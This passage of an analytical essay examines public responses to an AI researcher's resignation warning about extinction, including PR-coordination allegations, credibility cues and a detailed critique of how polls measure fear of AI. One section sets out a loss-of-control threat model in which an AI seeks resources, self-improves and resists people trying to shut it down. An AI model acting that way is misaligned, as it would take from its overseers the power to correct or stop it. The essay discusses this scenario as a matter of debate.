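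The safety donors' hundreds of millions went largely to research, careers and lobbying, and much of Leading the Future's $140 million goes to elections, so neither total measures spending on changing the public's mind about AI. Budgets for public messages are easier to compare. Build American AI plans to spend at least eight times as much on advertising as the Future of Life Institute's accelerator plans to spend in a year. At $5,000 per video, $10 million would buy 2,000 videos, while the accelerator's budget would buy 20 a month. This comparison leaves out ControlAI and other safety groups, and Build American AI also buys other kinds of advertising. Still, the figures make it hard to conclude that only one side is trying to manufacture opinion.

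Spending on promotion is also a poor measure of its effect. To learn whether a sponsored video frightened anyone, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't, as they do in message tests.

### Did Coxon have help?

Within days of Coxon's resignation, people were asking who was behind it. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) reprinted part of an editorial from the website Issues & Insights, which argued that a sudden panic over AI "can't be organic" because anyone who has worked in public relations knows there are no accidents. The editorial lists earlier warnings that caused no such panic, from the novel *Dune* in 1965 to the lab chiefs' statement in 2023.

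Earlier warnings weaken the argument that organisers caused the panic over Coxon's. Fortune (2026) counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon. A nonprofit organised the 2023 statement and the heads of three frontier labs signed it, which is far more organisation than anyone has alleged in Coxon's case. If organisers could start a panic whenever they liked, they would presumably have done it then.

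Coxon or someone close to him must have talked to the *Wall Street Journal* in advance, because the paper had its exclusive ready before the thread went up. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* calls this a "hybrid launch", in which the person's own post and a newspaper's story support each other. Companies routinely announce things this way.

Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, made a more detailed case on 15 September. He wrote that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, Coxon won a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, though Goertzel admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip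 at this point". He also pointed to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation that has long advised people to take jobs at the labs and change them from within. He concluded that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) who chose his timing and had his network's support.

If the biography is right, Coxon was already worried when he arrived. That would weaken the common reading of the story, in which an ordinary programmer was terrified by something he saw inside the labs. The rest of Goertzel's case is inference. A worried person might join a lab to change it, or because the work is interesting and well paid. Coxon spent three years on pretraining, which makes models more capable, a strange job for someone sent to slow their development. He was also open about his plans. Goertzel himself notes that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do public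 work like that of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario.

On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) alleged that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. An unnamed source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

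If DEY. only handled Coxon's interviews, it may have come in after the post took off. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) notes that Coxon had a Wikipedia article by the next day, and someone in that position gets more requests than one person can answer. His denial could then have been true, depending on when he made it. The claim about Soares is more serious because it would mean the firm knew about the resignation beforehand, but it rests on a single anonymous source. Even if that source is right, someone could have told the firm about the resignation without involving it in the thread.

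A booking agent's work can't explain the post's 100 million views either, because the post had passed that number by Wednesday afternoon, when the interviews were only beginning. DEY. could have had much more to do with Coxon's appearances on several television networks the following week.

People who made these charges often treated help with publicity as proof that Coxon was insincere or that his claims were false. Goertzel, however, calls the fear "heartfelt" while describing the whole affair as media manipulation. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", since he left before any of his equity vested. That rules out one motive, but he could still have wanted attention or a career in advocacy. Neither his motives nor the help he received affects whether AI could kill everyone by 2030. Similarly, paying a mother in Virginia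 to promote Build American AI's message doesn't make it false, and China is in fact trying to lead in AI.

Coordination reduces the number of independent sources behind a claim. Twenty influencers who work from one briefing document amount to one source, so a viewer who hears the same worry from all twenty has learned little more than from the first. Undisclosed funding hides this coordination from viewers. Evan Hubinger and the other Anthropic staff who backed Coxon are harder to discount, because they could each report what they had heard at work. But if they came to the company from the same movement and with the same fears, their agreement about the danger itself is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had started out unconcerned.

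## How audiences judge and answer the warnings

Most people who read an insider's warning cannot check it. They would need to know how labs train their models and how those models behave in tests, and much of that is secret. But they can ask what the insider knows, has given up and stands to gain, and whether colleagues agree.

### Cues about the speaker

Coxon clearly knows how to train models. Even Goertzel, who considers the resignation part of a media strategy, mentions Coxon's silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and says he would probably hire him for pretraining if he weren't a "doomer". But training a model is a different skill from predicting how later models will affect the world. Hinton and Bengio fear extinction, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are overstated, so readers who want to defer to the experts have to choose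 which ones.

Researchers working with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also found that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, was worry that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. These negative views could make AI scientists' warnings less believable, but they could also make them more believable to people who already suspect that the research is getting out of hand.

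Giving up a job or money is a costly signal, meaning an action that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who didn't mean it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticises much of what Coxon wrote but respects him for leaving his Anthropic shares behind. Suppose a reader thinks a departing researcher is equally likely to be frightened or seeking attention, and that frightened people give up their shares ten times as often as attention-seekers do. Learning that the researcher gave up his shares should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that he is frightened from 50% to 91%. It should hardly change the reader's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, because people have also given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

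Agreement from colleagues similarly makes a warning more believable. Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, and paddo concludes that the two never disagreed about the facts. In most whistleblower cases, the employer denies the story and the public has to decide whom to believe. Here, outsiders can be fairly confident that people at Anthropic really are afraid, though not that their fear is justified. But anyone who already suspects a publicity stunt will take Amodei's agreement as confirmation.

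A speaker's motives matter more to laypeople than to researchers, because laypeople are less able to check the argument and have to rely more on the speaker's honesty. That may be why so much of the public quarrel over Coxon was about shares and scholarships. The motives of people who offer reassurance matter too, because a company that sells AI gains when its customers aren't afraid of it.

A huge view count is poor evidence that a warning is credible, though it is tempting to rely on. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's claim is not more credible than earlier warnings just because it reached more people.

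### How many resignations to expect

Suppose the labs employ 5,000 researchers. Only 1% of them are alarmed about extinction, and 5% of those resign and say so in public. The expected number of resignation posts is

**5,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2.5**

So the public should expect to see two or three such posts even though 99% of researchers are not alarmed. If the fifty alarmed researchers decide independently, there is a 92% chance of at least one. But the same number of posts would also appear if alarm were common and resigning were rare:

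| Share of researchers alarmed | Number alarmed | Share of those who resign publicly | Expected posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.1% | 2.5 |

These three workforces look identical from outside. Somebody who sees a resignation can't infer from it that the whole lab is terrified, or that the 4,999 who stayed are calm. To tell the cases apart, we would need to survey the researchers or know how likely alarmed researchers are to resign.

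Coxon's account of his colleagues is better evidence of what they believe than the resignation alone, although he knew some teams much better than others.

His arguments can be sound even if few researchers share them, just as a crack in a bridge is there even if only one engineer in 5,000 notices it.

### Alarm and hope

Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, is in a group chat with other reporters who don't write about technology. After Coxon's post, an arts reporter in the chat asked for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". This was the first warning about AI to reach the group. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

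People can reasonably be alarmed without thinking extinction likely. If there is even a 1% chance that a technology will kill everyone, it deserves more attention than most news. But the 1% needs some support, or the same reasoning would justify alarm about any imagined doomsday. People can also be alarmed and still not know what to do. Forlini found little in the thread to pass on to the arts reporter, since its main appeal was to other researchers, and worried that it would produce more anxiety than change.

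Other people hope that the benefits will outweigh the danger, or that the danger can be managed. "Raymond", an AI professional interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), thought AI might pull humanity out of its "current downward spiral". If AI could cure common diseases, a delay of some years would lead to many deaths, and people who call for a slowdown ought to take those deaths into account.

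LeCun has given one of the more detailed arguments that the danger is manageable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks it down into its premises. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that each new threat will prompt a countermeasure, as has happened with earlier technologies. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate people, he says, their own AI assistants will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

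The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues against LeCun that countermeasures work only if people survive the first failure. A spam filter can be improved after it misses a message, but people can't recover from extinction. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. LeCun could fairly answer that no technology meets that standard. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

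### Is it marketing?

Many critics think the warnings are a form of advertising. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) calls them "criti-hype", or exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. These critics argue that investors and customers pay for powerful technology, so the public should discount what a company says about the dangers of its own product.

This suspicion is understandable because technology companies have often exaggerated what they could do. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the "marketing ploy" explanation is especially persuasive after scandals such as Theranos, the blood-testing company that misled investors about its machines. Jones adds that the industry has made alarming predictions about jobs for years, and that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10% without asking for evidence.

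The theory doesn't easily explain the motives of people who left without their shares. But warnings can promote AI even when the people who give them are sincere. Anthis and colleagues describe how a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can lose the call for regulation as it spreads. Investors and entrepreneurs then hear only that superintelligence is coming, and hurry to build it. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning that AI could kill everyone, played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

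This is a serious reason to be careful about how one warns people, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true. The charge that warnings are marketing is most useful against warnings that come without evidence. It gives people a reason not to take a company's word for the danger and to look for evidence the company did not produce.

Jones goes further and says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. That was too strong by October 2026, when models were already writing most of Anthropic's code. But the claim that this work will speed up until humans can't follow it is still a forecast.

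### Does it distract from present harms?

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on the harms of current AI, sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy.

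Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected statements like these and reconstructed the argument behind them. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

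They find the evidence for the first effect thin. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction, and probably increased both the investment and the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. As for the second effect, executives signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside many academics, politicians and philanthropists who don't share their interests. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral verdict, but readers can judge its arguments for themselves.)

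The objection that these warnings distract from present harms seems stronger for lawmakers than for the public. People can worry about several things at once, and an experiment found that reading stories about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. But legislatures have limited time, and a company that talks about future risks may face fewer questions about what its products have already done. To show that this has happened, critics would need to point to a bill on privacy or discrimination that stalled because its sponsors had turned to superintelligence.

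Talking about present harms may even make people more willing to listen to warnings about the future. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about each message. The most compelling story, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and a persuasive story need not be sound. But listeners of both political leanings apparently didn't feel they had to choose between worrying about present harms and worrying about future ones.

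### How exactly would it happen?

Many readers complained that Coxon gave no details. Taylor Lorenz, who reported on the paid influencer campaign for American AI, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Jones asked how AI would wipe out humanity and found almost no answer.

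Lorenz and Krietzberg wanted evidence of misconduct, such as emails showing that executives had ignored a danger. Without such evidence, regulators have nothing specific to correct, and Lorenz fears that general panic will lead to "terrible policy". This is a fair criticism of Coxon's thread, though he may have had legal reasons to hold back documents. Forlini suggests that a post without documents makes it easier for other researchers to speak up, since they needn't prove a case either. Forlini writes that Coxon proposed no new legislation, which is a little harsh, because Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving models.

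Jones wanted to know how AI could cause human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes that researchers usually discuss, one of which is misuse or accident. Scientists have already shown that an AI system built to design medicines could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. With similar help, a small group might one day design a disease that spreads easily and resists treatment. Each step is fairly easy to picture, but a weapon that killed millions would still have to kill billions more to cause extinction.

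The other route is loss of control, and it has more steps:

1. Developers fail to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.
2. The AI seeks survival and resources, as the idea of instrumental convergence predicts.
3. It improves itself until it is far more capable than people.
4. People notice that something is wrong and try to shut it down or change its goals, and it resists.
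5. It wins, because it can plan further ahead and anticipate what they will do.

Sceptics can point out that this account still doesn't explain how anybody dies. People who believe it usually answer that a beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to name the winning move. But the beginner knows that the champion is better and is trying to win, and in the case of AI both points are in dispute. The comparison therefore justifies the missing detail in the last step, but it doesn't support the first four.

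### Indifference

Some people feel little when they hear the warnings. "Sergio", another of the professionals in the study by Anthis and colleagues, said that when he hears "catastrophic", or anything else that sounds too alarming, "I switch off completely". Speakers who choose the strongest word may lose listeners like him.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists three psychological barriers that could explain this response. People avoid thinking about death. They also misjudge exponential growth, so they may not realise that something that doubles every four months will be eight times as large in a year. Finally, extinction by AI has no connection to anything in their own lives, whereas most people know somebody who could lose a job to AI.

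Indifference can be a sensible choice as well as a mistake caused by these barriers. An ordinary person can do very little about superintelligence, has heard many predictions of doom that came to nothing, and has more immediate responsibilities. Deciding that the subject isn't worth their time doesn't show that the risk is small, though. And senators from both parties responded to Coxon within about two days, which suggests that public attention can influence politicians even when no individual can do much.

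### What people argue when somebody records them

The examples so far show that people respond in these ways, but not how often. Several teams have studied larger collections of discussions, though each collection over-represents certain kinds of people.

Koçak and colleagues used the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, in which scientists, entrepreneurs and other guests give long interviews. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. The full collection has 1,943 conclusions, and the team looked closely at three topics:

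| Topic | Conclusions | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral | Opposing pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 209 | 87 | 106 | 16 | 82% |
| Jobs | 120 | 66 | 36 | 18 | 37% |
| Human relationships | 98 | 36 | 29 | 33 | 26% |

Pessimistic conclusions outnumbered optimistic ones on existential risk, and the reverse was true on jobs. These are counts of conclusions, and one guest could contribute several, sometimes on both sides. The most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. On the optimistic side, 10 speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. On jobs, 17 speakers expected automation of routine tasks to move people into higher-level work.

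The last column comes from comparing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In most pairs on existential risk, the two conclusions could not both be true, but in most pairs on jobs they could, because one speaker may think that AI will make society richer and another that the gains will go to a few people. For example, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the transition would work out without intervention.

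The guests seldom argued about present facts. On existential risk, such facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the underlying disagreements. About two thirds of the disagreements were about predictions or causes, and new evidence could in principle narrow these. The interviews ended four months before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so they don't show how the guests would explain it.

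Anthis and colleagues combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts. They found three recurring debates: whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from data and scale, whether AI is a tool or something closer to a colleague, and whether to slow down or speed up. When the professionals discussed moral questions, they tended to stress either benefits or risks, whereas many AI scientists in the questionnaire saw a great deal of both. Perhaps people pick one side in conversation even when they would choose both on a form. But the contrast may not mean much, because the interviews covered only 44 people recruited through LinkedIn events and a single researcher coded them.

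Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 Reddit posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction and used language models to sort them by theme. They put 146 posts, or 12.3%, under alignment, existential risk and related worries, which implies that they classified about 1,185 posts, roughly half of those they had collected. Addiction and dependency was a larger theme, with 176 posts, as might be expected in a sample drawn partly from a forum about addiction. Fear was concentrated in posts about control and technical risk.

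No published study seems to have counted the replies to Coxon's thread in this way. Journalists and bloggers have quoted dozens of the replies, but chose ones that were famous, funny or useful to their argument.

### Why commenters do not represent readers

Even a complete count of the replies would not show what readers thought, because people with strong feelings are more likely to reply. Suppose 10,000 people read a warning. 9,000 are indifferent, and 0.1% of them reply, giving 9 replies. Another 500 are frightened, and 2% of them reply, giving 10. The last 500 think the warning is ridiculous, and 4% of them reply, giving 20. Scornful readers then write more than half of the 39 replies, though they make up only 5% of the readers, and the indifferent majority writes less than a quarter.

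Real gaps can be just as wide. Researchers at Montclair State University counted posts on X during the last full week of October 2025, shortly before New Jersey elected a governor. They found 230,277 posts for Jack Ciattarelli (68%) and 108,640 for Mikie Sherrill, but Sherrill won by nearly 14 percentage points.

The same university centre studied the spring 2025 trend of using AI to redraw photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Montclair State University's *Ghibli AI trend produces 514.3% more negative than positive social media posts* describes widespread interest and amusement, but also about six negative posts for every positive one. People who enjoyed their cartoon portraits may have had less reason to write about AI than people who were angry about it.

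## How polls measure belief in extinction by AI

Published figures for the share of Americans who fear extinction by AI range from 4% to over 70%. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, reported the 4% figure. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Any change in opinion between those polls can't be the main reason for the gap, because figures from April 2023 alone range from 4% to 46%.

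The 46% comes from YouGov (2023), which asked people how concerned they were. Two later polls asked what people thought likely: Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and a survey of voters in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk) gave people no list of dangers and counted those who brought up AI themselves.

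| Pollster and date | Sample | Question (exact words in quotation marks) | Answer counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Which of these is the single most likely cause of human extinction? | AI | 4% |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Likely | 27% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2026 | 300 adults | "Please list three events, in order of probability", that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | AI, robots or computers in any of the three places | 34% |
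| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth"? | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23 to 27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is it that this prediction "will come true at some point in the future": "AI will destroy humanity"? | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |

### Picking one cause or rating each

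In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Like the 3% of AI researchers who named existential risk as their one main worry, the 4% leaves out people who see a serious danger from AI but a greater one from something else.

People who rate each cause of extinction separately can call all of them likely. Later in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens about nine possible causes. Of these, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 44% thought the same of AI and 25% of an alien invasion. In August 2025, respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could choose up to three causes from a list, and 16% chose AI while 2% chose aliens. The change of format probably explains most of the drop for aliens, since Americans' fear of them is unlikely to have fallen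 so far in two years. It probably also explains much of AI's fall from 44% to 16%.

### With and without a list

A list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of, so the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of existential risk, doesn't provide one. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". Its surveys show a steep rise:

| Survey | Named AI unprompted |
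|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

A rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be chance, even in surveys of only 300 people. The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that the rise is speeding up, but with samples this small the true increase since December 2025 could plausibly be from about 3 to 17 points.

These figures measure how many people connect AI with extinction, not how many expect it. The question is about events that "could potentially" end humanity, so a respondent can put AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, and think all three very unlikely. The author says the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself and puts more trust in the trend.

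Showing people a list of possible causes of extinction may not raise the share who choose AI. In December 2025, 24% named AI without a list, while 16% had chosen it from YouGov's list four months earlier. Both surveys allowed up to three answers, but YouGov's list reminded people of asteroids, volcanoes and the bees dying out (which 11% chose), and these used up some of their answers. The two samples also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

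### What "concerned" means

People who tell YouGov they are concerned about extinction by AI may mean that they think it is likely, or that it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance at 40% could honestly answer "very concerned", and so could someone who puts it at 1% but has small children and can't bear the thought. Rethink Priorities raised this problem soon after the poll came out, and added that people might instead be reporting how anxious they feel.

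YouGov's poll about nine causes shows that people can think a cause of extinction is likely without being concerned about it. In the poll, 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably some of those who expect God to end the world don't think that would be bad. For AI, the two figures were almost the same, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned, though these were not necessarily the same people.

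Rethink Priorities asked separately how much people worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. So most of the 46% who say they are concerned about the end of the human race probably don't worry about it a lot in daily life.

A better questionnaire measures likelihood and severity separately, as *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) does. Respondents set one slider for the chance that AI leads to extinction in the next decade or two, and another for how much extinction would matter to society. The first slider runs from 0% to 100%, so respondents can give a small chance exactly. But it starts at 0, so anyone who leaves it there appears to have ruled extinction out.

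Pollsters also ask how concerned people are about different outcomes. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". AI could dominate humans without killing anyone, so using this figure in a headline about extinction would be misleading.

### Deadlines and answer options

Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Neither YouGov, in the poll that found 44%, nor Yahoo/YouGov specified a time frame, so a respondent could agree that AI will "at some point" destroy humanity while expecting humanity to last another ten thousand years.

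Poll results also depend on the answer choices. Rethink Priorities let people answer "slightly likely", which it did not count towards the 9% or the 22%. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, the nearest choices were "somewhat likely", which counts towards the 53%, and "not very likely", which doesn't. Somebody who thinks the chance is about one in ten might choose either. Only 20% called the destruction of humanity "very likely", so most of the 53% chose "somewhat likely".

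Yahoo/YouGov also gave people no "not sure" option on this question. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 13% chose that option. Leaving them out raises the share who were concerned from 46% to about 53%. This shows that a missing option can move a result by several points, though the match with the Yahoo/YouGov figure is a coincidence, since the questions differ in other ways.

### Introductions that cite experts

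YouGov asked its 20,810 respondents about a pause in AI development before it asked them about extinction. The pause question mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the 2023 pause letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had frightened people. In its second poll, YouGov asked about extinction first, added the other eight causes, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned. The warning may have made no difference, but YouGov changed several things at once, and the effects of those changes could have cancelled out.

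YouGov then tested whether the introduction to the pause question affected answers by randomly giving each person one of three versions. Support for a pause was 57% with no introduction, 61% with the technology leaders' letter, and 60% with the letter and its critics. Only about 333 people saw each version, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. In the first poll, just after the letter came out, 69% had supported a pause when asked the version with the letter. Timing or the earlier questions may have affected support more than the introduction did.

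How a pollster describes AI may have a larger effect. Monmouth University found that 9% of people expected AI to do more good than harm, and three months later Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. It also offered fewer answer choices, so the description can't explain all of the 39-point gap.

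### The same ban with 63% and 21% support

The clearest recent example of a wording effect concerns policy and comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute advocates stricter regulation of AI, so it has an interest in the result, but it published all its questions.

Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, which the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives in full. Wording may partly explain that range, though the questions also describe different policies. The question that got 59% included critics' fears of too much government influence and slower American development. The one that got 78% mentioned no drawback to mandatory "guardrails" and offered "no regulation" as the only alternative.

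The institute also described one policy in almost the same words and changed only the alternative. The policy was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's:

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support among voters for banning more powerful AI was 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, so campaigners and opponents could each truthfully report the figure that suits them. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no regulation than as a call for a ban, which seems right. It also found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

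Another of the institute's questions is much weaker evidence. The institute asked voters whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Although 84% agreed, they had to give one answer to both claims. A voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it would probably agree. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, whatever the subject.

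Pollsters can check whether a question's format makes people more likely to agree by writing a statement and its opposite. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes one statement that human doctors will still manage treatment better than AI in 10–20 years, and another that AI will be as good or better. If two similar groups each saw one of these statements and most people in both groups agreed, the pollster would know that the format was producing some of the agreement.

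### Samples and margins of error

To get a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random from the population, for example from a list of home addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Most polls about AI and extinction instead use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory both recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks.

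Neither kind of sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If women make up 57% of a sample but 51% of the country, each woman's answer counts for a little less than one person and each man's for a little more. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so the person with the highest weight counted almost a hundred times as much as the person with the lowest.

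Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because the result depends heavily on a few people. The design effect measures this loss, and it enters the margin of error, which shows how far a result is likely to be off purely through the luck of who was in the sample. By convention, the margin covers 95% of such chance errors. YouGov's August 2025 poll had 1,128 respondents, and its weights had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.851. For a result near 50%:

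1. Margin for a simple random sample: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,128) = 2.9 points
2. Design effect: 1 + 0.851² = 1.72
3. Margin after weighting: 2.9 × √1.72 = **3.8 points**

That is the margin YouGov published. The 1,128 people were about as informative as a simple random sample of 654 (1,128 ÷ 1.72). The margin is smaller for results far from 50%, and is about 2.8 points for the 16% who chose AI.

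Some pollsters don't adjust their margin of error for weighting. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, gives a margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 weighted interviews, which is the figure for a simple random sample. With a design effect like YouGov's, the margin would be 2.9 points.

The margin of error doesn't show whether a sample was random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based panel of 1,320 adults, with a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points, only slightly smaller than the 3.8 points for YouGov's opt-in panel. The formula for the margin assumes random selection, so using it for an opt-in panel relies on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers' answers match those of a random sample.

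That hope could fail on this subject in particular. In YouGov's poll about nine causes, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If 20% of the country used AI often but 30% of an online panel did, and everyone else answered like the people who never use it, the panel would show 45% concerned when the true figure was 42%. Weighting by age, education and vote might remove some of this error, but interviewing more people from the same panel would not.

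The margin of error also doesn't account for people who refuse to take part, careless or dishonest answers, or problems with the question itself. With 20,810 respondents, YouGov's 46% has a margin of less than one point, but that margin doesn't reflect the fact that people understood the question in at least three ways.

### Do people have a settled view?

Few people have had a reason to decide whether AI will end the human race, and many may make up an answer when a pollster asks. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions". People who give them aren't lying, but they could answer differently if the pollster changed the wording slightly or asked again a week later.

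Poll totals are fairly steady, but this is weak evidence that individuals hold real, steady opinions. In April 2023, YouGov twice found that 46% of respondents were concerned. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports another survey from that year, in which 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. If everyone answered a yes-or-no question by flipping a coin, the total would also be close to 50% every time.

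Asking the same people twice is more useful. Annenberg did this with 1,241 people, in February to March and again in June to July 2026. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative barely moved, from 42% to 39%. Individual answers changed more. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to the others and 0 that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation for how often they used AI, which is a matter of fact, was about the same at 0.66. So people seem to have real views on whether AI is good or bad for the country, though not firm ones. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and I expect those answers would be less stable because extinction is more remote.

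Some answers about extinction seem inconsistent. In YouGov's poll about nine causes, 43% were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, but later in the same poll 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned about a particular cause ought to be concerned about the general outcome, so naming a cause must have made some people concerned who weren't before. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

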